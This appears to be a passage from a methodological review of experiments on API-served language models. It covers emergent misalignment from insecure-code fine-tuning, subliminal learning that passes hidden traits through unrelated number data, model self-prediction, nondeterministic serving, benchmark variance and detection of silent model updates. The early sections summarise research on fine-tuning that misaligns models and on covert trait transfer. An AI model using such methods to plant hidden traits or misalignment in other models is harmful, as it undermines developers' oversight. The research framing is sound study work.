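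Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to excessive training. On the open models, they saved a copy every few steps and compared each one with a copy trained on secure code. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, they found no significant difference up to step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding task. They could not obtain such intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate (the size of each training step). This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance. However, the early copies may have differed by too little for the comparison to detect. Their explanation is also compatible with the persona explanation, since a model could learn a bad persona and only begin to show it late in training.

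### Subliminal learning

Emergent misalignment comes from data that are visibly bad. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that appear unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment in four steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a system prompt that makes it love cats.
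2. Have the teacher answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on those requests and answers.
4. Ask the student about the trait, for example what its favourite animal is.

The researchers filter the teacher's answers before step 3 to remove any mention of the trait. They also train a second student on numbers from a teacher without the trait, to test whether training on numbers alone can change a student's preferences.

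The numbers might still contain a hidden meaning that any model could learn, just as people associate 13 with bad luck. Cloud and colleagues tested this by training students that started from a different base model than the teacher. If the numbers had such a meaning, these students should have acquired the trait too. Students whose starting weights were independent of the teacher's generally did not, which suggested that teacher and student must share an initialisation, the random weights from which training began, for the trait to transfer.

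The team also had a theoretical argument, which is simplest for a single small training step. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on the training text. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

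Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is a positive step size. Multiplying by Δ_T gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix in place of J, so the inequality no longer follows, though this doesn't prove that transfer is impossible. The argument also covers only one training step on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the students in the experiment train for many steps on sampled numbers.

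In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the claim about initialisation directly. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, some trained from the same starting weights on differently ordered data and others from different starting weights. They counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

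| Teacher and student (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the 19 percent in the last row is far above chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary for transfer. Sharing them made transfer much stronger in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo, another open family. In OLMo, 37 percent of students beat every control, both when they shared only the starting weights with their teacher and when they shared neither the weights nor the training text. The results still support the weaker claim that transfer is strongest when teacher and student are the same model.

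Judging by the percentages in the last row, Tang and colleagues did about 26,000 student runs, because they tried many training settings in search of weak effects. Researchers paying a provider for every run would probably have missed an effect this small and reported none. Another difficulty with closed models is that only the company knows which of its models share an initialisation, although a researcher can observe which endpoints pass a trait to which others.

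Researchers still disagree about how the trait passes from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect in small Qwen and Gemma models and argues that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in the activations that pushes the model towards the trait. Tang and colleagues found that much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Earlier studies of instruction-tuned models had found that similar changes largely eliminated the transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the phenomenon as apparently brittle, which fits these uneven results.

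### Whether a model can predict its own behaviour

Fine-tuning can also test a model's self-knowledge. A model's direct answers about itself are poor evidence, since it may repeat what its training text says about AI. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than a second model can when both are fine-tuned on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

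A typical question gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asks for the second character of the word it would add. If the model adds "Fuji" when given the sentence alone, the correct answer is "u". The model must answer without writing out any reasoning first. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on the same number of questions about the first model's behaviour. They tested both on types of task that neither had seen in training.

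| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Testing in both directions matters because GPT-4o's greater general ability could explain why it was better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o, but not why Llama was better at predicting Llama. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. Nor did the models seem able to predict the answers before training, since most did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

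In a second experiment, the team changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This data contained no questions about predictions. The changed model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. If the model had merely memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

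Binder and colleagues call this ability introspection, which they define as access to facts that a model could not have derived from its training data. Their experiment doesn't fully meet this definition, which requires the second model to have the first model's training data. The second model saw only examples of the first model's behaviour, and nobody outside OpenAI could give another model GPT-4o's training data. The results support a narrower conclusion, that a model can use something about its own processing that examples of its answers don't convey. The team suggests that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second character.

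This ability is of limited use for learning about a model's goals. The models could not predict properties of longer answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in to a user who asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5 percent of the time after training on its own behaviour, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's reaction correctly 76.5 percent of the time.

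### What the provider keeps hidden

According to Binder and colleagues, OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes the company's service as training all the weights. The common alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The choice of method affects what a study can conclude. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites researchers who argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. In response, Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of a Pythia model and still found the effect. Researchers could not run the same test on GPT-4o without knowing which method its endpoint uses.

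If two copies of a closed model go through the same hidden fine-tuning process, researchers can still validly compare the effects of their datasets. Comparisons between companies' models are weaker. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* trained its GPT models through OpenAI's service and its Qwen models with LoRA, so a difference between the two families could come from the models or from the training method. Researchers also have only partial control over some settings. Dubiński and colleagues set a learning-rate multiplier of 2, but the provider chooses the rate it multiplies.

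Providers also screen customers' training data. Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI moderates fine-tuning datasets for GPT-4o, and they moved their GPT-4o-mini results to an appendix because they had little control over the process. Screening can confound a paired design. For example, a provider might reject a dataset of harmful medical advice but accept its harmless control. If the researcher deletes the 500 most harmful items and resubmits, the two datasets differ in size and subject matter as well as in the quality of the advice. Deleting the matching 500 items from the control restores the comparison, but the experiment then covers only the milder cases.

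Even a clean comparison shows only the effect of the added training, not the effect of the company's original training. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on biased loan decisions may be enough to make it favour name A, but the original model could have acquired any such preference from web text or from human ratings of its answers instead. Fine-tuning also comes after the company's safety training, and the same 6,000 examples might have much less effect if they were scattered through the far larger set of text used to train the model initially.

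Repeating a study on open weights answers some of these questions. The researcher can choose the training method, save copies at every stage and examine the activations. Other laboratories can rerun the experiment for as long as someone keeps the files. But the choice of open model matters, because a replication on a model with 8 billion parameters might have found no emergent misalignment and led researchers to doubt the GPT-4o result. Fine-tuning several large open models and the closed one on the same datasets gives stronger evidence, because an effect that appears in all of them is unlikely to depend on one company's hidden process.

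### The closure of OpenAI's service and what remains

OpenAI is ending the service behind most of the closed-model results in this section. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a user quotes an email in which the company says it is "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". OpenAI set out three stages:

| Date | Who loses the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs |
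|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run fine-tuning |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

The first two stages have already excluded new research groups that want to check the published results. Existing fine-tuned copies will remain usable until their base models shut down, on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Groups that still have access should collect and publish a large set of answers from their copies before then.

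Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, may give some researchers more time. It announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) that current customers could continue to train both models. In May 2026, Microsoft also began offering reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to customers with approved access. In this method, a grading program scores the model's answers, and training favours those with high scores. A researcher can train copies of the model under two grading rules and compare them, but can't keep the training text the same, because each copy trains on its own answers.

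Google Cloud listed Gemini 2.5 Pro among its tunable models in 2025, but a customer complained in the thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that no Gemini 3 model supported fine-tuning. Support arrived with Gemini 3.8 Flash in November 2026. Google Cloud's documentation describes a tuned model as newly learned parameters combined with the original model, which gives some indication of the fine-tuning method.

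In July 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, listed four of Amazon's Nova language models as available for fine-tuning, along with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Researchers can use any of these services to test whether emergent misalignment or subliminal learning occurs in another company's models. The documentation and announcements cited here don't list GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 as available for fine-tuning on any of them, so only the companies that own the strongest closed models can run experiments on how training changes those models.

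## Why identical requests give different answers

Repeating a request usually produces a different answer, and all the designs so far average over these differences. Most of the variation comes from the deliberate random draw of tokens. The rest, known as nondeterministic serving, comes from the computing system. Researchers can see it most clearly at temperature 0, where there is no random draw and identical requests should produce identical text.

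Identical requests often give the same answer. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24 percent of repeated runs at temperature 0, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 9 percent. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that, even at temperature 0, "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls". The newest closed models no longer accept a temperature setting, so most of the evidence comes from older or open models.

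### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding removes the 0.1 because it is too small relative to 10^20. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. Language models usually run in less precise formats, where this happens with ordinary numbers too. One common format, BF16, has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order gives 1.0078 in BF16, but adding the 1 before the 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

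A model adds up thousands of products to calculate each token's score. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why the order of these additions varies. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch. If the batch is large, each processor core can complete whole sums by itself. If it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and then add up the parts, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a researcher can neither see nor control.

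An older explanation was that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. He tested this by running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), and every result was identical. The results differed only when he changed the batch size. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) agrees that, when generating text, current models rarely use operations whose result depends on which core finishes first. *Detent* (2026) adds that the batch can affect how several GPUs combine their results, and that reusing stored calculations from earlier requests can change the order of operations.

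A rounding difference changes the chosen token only if two tokens are almost tied. Yuan's team gives an example in which a model answered the same question on two system configurations. On one, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On the other, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. At temperature 0, the answers therefore continued with different words. They could then diverge completely, because a model bases each new token on the text so far.

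Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility* by running the same prompts repeatedly, alongside different prompts each time. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. The pattern was similar across four open models, several types of GPU and batch sizes from 2 to 16. In the loan example, this variation would mostly affect borderline applications.

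### A thousand identical requests

Horace He and his colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. They received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so answers can differ in wording without differing in accuracy.

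The team then replaced the software's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, with batch-invariant versions. These add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batch effects caused the variation, although the test covered only one prompt and one model.

Reproducible answers take longer to generate. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a later version that had one improved kernel. *LLM-42* (2026) found a larger slowdown on a server handling 11 requests at once. When one request had to be reproducible, the whole batch used the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

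More recent systems reportedly have less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding as a lower-overhead alternative, because standard kernels can give consistent results if the batch size never changes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of its own batch-invariant kernels as negligible, and *Detent* claims nearly the speed of standard software. These are the developers' own claims, but if they are accurate, overhead will be a weaker reason for providers not to offer reproducible answers.

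### How much test scores vary

A model can give different answers to identical requests even when its settings are meant to prevent this. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. On some sets, the accuracy of a model's best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. On 100 college maths questions with examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half the questions. When Atil's team ran a small Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its answers did not vary.

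Yuan and colleagues tested open models on 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They used temperature 0 and compared BF16 with FP32, a format that stores numbers more precisely. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
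|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write long reasoning before they answer, which gives a small difference more chances to grow. Scores also vary more on small tests. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, and marking each answer right or wrong by coin toss would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The first model's score varied about that much at a setting that many evaluators treat as free of randomness. On the 500 problems of MATH500, most of the variation averaged out.

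Agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, get scores that vary a lot between runs, even on large tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They used two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the standard deviation, although ten runs are too few to show whether it rose.

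The runs diverged early, typically at token 5 for one model at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a model that scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another. With agents, however, some variation may come from the tools and their timing rather than from the model's server.

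### Hardware, expert routing, seeds and fingerprints

Successive requests to a commercial API are likely to go to different GPUs. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the prompt "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. Neither this result nor the table above separates the effect of hardware from that of batch size.

Expert routing may also make answers vary. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) describes a method that limits how many tokens each expert can process and drops the excess. If other customers' tokens fill an expert, a researcher's token might skip it, which could change the calculation far more than rounding does. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) listed expert routing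 among several disputed explanations for varying answers at temperature 0. In He's experiment, the answers of Qwen3-235B, a mixture of experts, stopped varying once the order of addition was fixed, which suggests that routing alone is not a sufficient explanation. Outsiders can't tell whether a closed endpoint drops tokens.

A seed fixes only the random numbers used to choose tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Suppose the software answers "Yes" when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the probability of "Yes", and the seed produces 0.502. If rounding moves the probability from 0.500 to 0.503, the answer changes from "No" to "Yes" despite the fixed seed. Such a switch is unlikely at any one token but becomes more likely over a long answer. At 0.1 percent per token, two 1,000-token answers with the same seed would be identical only 37 percent of the time.

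In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a `system_fingerprint`, a code in the response that identifies the configuration of its servers. By September 2025, according to *Agents of Discovery* (2025), OpenAI's API offered no seeding. Researchers should save the fingerprint wherever an endpoint returns one, because a new code means the configuration has changed. A matching code doesn't guarantee identical answers, since two requests to the same configuration can still fall into different batches.

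### When the noise matters

Nondeterministic serving hardly affects a rate estimated from many sampled answers. Suppose the probability of approving a loan fluctuates around 50 percent from request to request, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A single yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.25, of which the fluctuation contributes only 0.0001. The usual standard error already includes this contribution, so researchers don't need to correct for it. Chauvin and colleagues also say that the noise from temperature sampling "far outweighs" the unintentional noise from serving.

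Fu and colleagues, however, expect rounding to have a non-negligible effect on the text even when the temperature is above zero. The two statements are compatible because rounding can change any particular answer, including the whole course of a long one, while hardly affecting how often the endpoint approves loans.

The noise matters when a conclusion rests on a few runs. If an agent's score on the 500 software problems has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, two single runs of that agent will differ by 3 points or more about 16 percent of the time. A 3-point improvement that a developer reports from one run of each version may therefore be only noise.

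A laboratory that needs to reproduce an exact answer from an open-weights model can use batch-invariant kernels, or run the model in FP32, as Yuan and colleagues recommend for single runs at temperature 0. Outsiders can do neither on a closed endpoint. A replication should therefore test whether each kind of answer appears at the same rate as in the original study, and the original team should publish the model's full answers so that others can recheck the scoring.

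### Time of day as a source of bias

These calculations assume that the noise is independent across requests. But busy hours tend to produce larger batches, so requests sent in the same hour may all shift in the same direction. Suppose an endpoint approves 52 percent of loan files at night and 50 percent during the day. A researcher who tests name A overnight and name B the next day will find a 2-point effect of the name even if the name has none. Sending more requests makes this worse, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

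Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one multiple-choice physics problem to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. The average score was 0.63 out of 1. They attributed about 20 percent of the variance in the three-hourly averages to daily and weekly cycles, which together moved the score by up to 0.14. They suggest that the provider may have used processing that needed less compute at busy times, but they did not test this.

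The evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. The researchers tested each frequency separately at the 5 percent level. With about 87 frequencies, around four would pass by chance, and they found six. None of the six matched a cycle of exactly 24 hours, although the team argues that a daily cycle that varies over the week would produce peaks on either side of 24 hours. They also used only one problem and had no locally run model for comparison. In *Agents of Discovery*, GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend, but its average performance was fairly stable over five days.

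A researcher comparing versions of a prompt should send them all within a few minutes of each other, in random order, so that each version is equally exposed to busy and quiet periods. This takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the effect of those periods turns out to be small. All versions should also go through the same service, because a provider may process a large batch job hours later than live requests. For estimating an average rate rather than a difference between versions, Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading requests evenly over at least a full week. This doesn't protect against lasting changes to the endpoint, which can happen at any time.

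### How many runs, and what to report

To compare two agents on a fixed set of tasks, the number of complete runs needed for each agent is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants again stand for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the following numbers for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiments:

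| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The smallest numbers in the table apply only if σ is already known. One run gives no estimate of σ and two give a very poor one, so a researcher working with a new agent should begin with about five to ten runs.

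Repeating requests helps less when the aim is to estimate results on new tasks than on the tasks tested. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured intraclass correlations, the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks, of 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. Compared with one run per task, unlimited repeats would therefore reduce the standard error by 23 percent for the least consistent model and about 3 percent for the most consistent. Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the remaining noise in such comparisons usually comes more from variation in the models' answers than from the choice of questions.

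Setting the temperature to 0 is not a substitute for repeats. *GYROval* cites a warning by Miller that doing so may only move the variance elsewhere. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 1, repeats can reduce the variance per question from 1/4 to 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, which is either right or wrong, so the variance stays at 1/4 however often the researcher asks. The setting can also change the result. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 31.4 percent of the software problems at temperature 1 but 20.4 percent at temperature 0.

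For a test score, a paper should give the result of every run, the mean and the standard deviation. Atil and colleagues recommend reporting the highest and lowest scores, but the gap between them grows with the number of runs. It averages about 1.7 standard deviations over three runs and 3.1 over ten, so readers can't compare it between studies with different numbers of runs. For agents, Bjarnason and colleagues also report the share of tasks solved in at least one of several attempts and the share solved in all of them. One agent solved 34.4 percent of tasks in an average run, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5 percent in all five. The last figure matters to users who need the agent to work every time.

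The paper should also state when the requests ran, including the time zone, the order in which the researcher sent the different versions, and whether the requests ran live or as a batch job. It should also report failed requests and retries, because they may cluster at busy times.

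## Updates, substitutions and retirements of served models

Averaging over many requests reduces random variation between answers, but it doesn't remove the effect of a lasting change to an endpoint. Companies retrain models, adjust their serving software and retire old versions, often while studies are under way. Changes to what an endpoint serves that the company doesn't announce to users are called silent updates. A silent update between two parts of an experiment can look exactly like a treatment effect.

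### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows some of their GPT-4 results.

| Task | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime (accuracy) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
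| Code that passed after removal of other text | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Medical exam (accuracy) | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The two rows on code show that a single score can be misleading. The June version wrote better programs but put formatting marks around them, and the testing software rejected anything that wasn't pure code.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers took it to prove. A model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it changes which abilities the model displays for a given prompt.

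Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the first version of the study, which had tested the models on 500 numbers that were all prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, this change in the usual answer looked like a collapse in mathematical skill.

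Chen and colleagues then revised the study to include 500 primes and 500 composites, the version shown in the table. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50 percent on this set, so the March version's 84 percent was better than guessing. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, roughly 95 percent of which have such a factor. The March version could identify 16,450 as even, but with harder numbers it often listed the possible divisors and gave an answer without testing them.

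Both teams found that the June version ignored an instruction to reason step by step. Its answers on the prime numbers averaged 4 characters, down from 638. James Zou, one of the study's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say" whether the models were getting better or worse in general. For an experimenter, a change in behaviour is enough to spoil a comparison, whether or not the model has improved overall.

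On the opinion survey, GPT-3.5 answered 27 percent of questions differently in June than in March. To find out how much of this was chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, a control that many later studies lack. The two March runs differed on 2.8 percent of questions and the two June runs on 7.0 percent, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference between versions.

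OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dated names, so users could tell they were different. A researcher needs a statistical test to detect a silent update.

### Testing whether the answers have changed

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. The researcher collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, or from one endpoint at two times, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each set and between the sets:

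MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from distribution P, and z and z′ are two answers from distribution Q, all to the same prompt. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues define k as the number of positions at which both answers have the same token.

Suppose the answers to a loan question are single words, and the approval rate has fallen from 95 to 85 percent. Two old answers match 90.5 percent of the time, two new answers 74.5 percent, and an old and a new answer 81.5 percent. The MMD is 0.905 + 0.745 − 2 × 0.815 = 0.02. As in the test by Rauba and colleagues, the researcher then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times to see how large an MMD chance alone would produce.

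In simulations with open models, the test detected altered versions of a model with a median power of 77.4 percent, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Some of these versions were quantised, with their weights stored in fewer digits to save memory. Others added a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that identifies it as machine-written. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantisation.

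The team then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

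*AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers who only add their own system prompt, so a failed test doesn't show that a provider is cheating. A failed test is still useful to an experimenter, because an added system prompt also changes the treatment.

Researchers can check an API that serves an open model against answers generated from the published weights, but for a closed model they can only compare against earlier answers from the same endpoint. That comparison can show that something has changed since the earlier answers were collected, but not whether those answers came from the advertised model.

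### Tracking log-probabilities over time

Where an endpoint returns log-probabilities, monitoring can be much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", request a single token and record the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They repeat this several times in each of two periods and calculate

S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

where ā_i and b̄_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods and n is the number of different tokens observed. A permutation test again shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

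The team made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They measured how well each test separated altered from unaltered models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, while model equality testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with model equality testing. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect because it changes the weights far less.

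Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. The table shows six of the providers.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius AI | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
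| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |

Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, so a commercial endpoint can change even when the model's weights are public. One of the other three affected GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, while the team found no change in a GPT-4o snapshot on OpenAI's service.

No provider confirmed a change, so the 37 cases are statistical findings without independent confirmation. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius AI said that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks AI and xAI did not reply.

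The result for OpenAI also does not rule out small changes. The monitoring covered about 375,000 endpoint-hours, so an ordinary test at the 5 percent level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. To avoid them, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "Yes" from 67 to 60 percent, raises "No" from 24 to 30 percent and barely affects a third token. S would be only about 0.12. Such a change would badly distort a loan experiment but would fall below the threshold for reporting.

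The OpenAI endpoints showed no large changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of observation, but the true rate is still quite uncertain. If changes occur independently, the 95 percent upper limit is about 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, reached a less favourable conclusion about OpenAI using system fingerprints, the codes that identify a server configuration. They collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names over two months and found no endpoint stable enough to identify a fixed system, even when its name included a date. The two studies are compatible, since a company can reconfigure its servers without changing the answers enough to trigger Chauvin's rule. A dated name is still better than an alias, but it doesn't guarantee a fixed configuration.

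### Prompts on which the model is undecided

The newest closed models don't return log-probabilities, so researchers need a cheap way to detect model changes from the output text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability.

At a low temperature, these prompts are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose "Yes" and "No" have equal scores and an update raises the score of "Yes" by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of drawing "Yes" rather than "No" rises from 50 to 52.5 percent. At a temperature of 0.05, the update multiplies the odds by exp(0.1/0.05) ≈ 7.4, and the probability rises to 88 percent. If "Yes" had started well ahead of "No", it would have won nearly every draw before and after the update, so the researcher would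 not have detected the change.

The team finds these prompts by sending many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints they tested. Detection was about as good as with log-probabilities and cost one-thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models don't let the caller lower the temperature, so this extra sensitivity is unavailable on them. Undecided prompts are still the best choice at a fixed temperature. If an update shifts the log-odds of an answer by a small amount δ, and the researcher has n answers from before and n from after, the ratio of the observed change to its standard error is roughly

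δ √[n p(1 − p) / 2]

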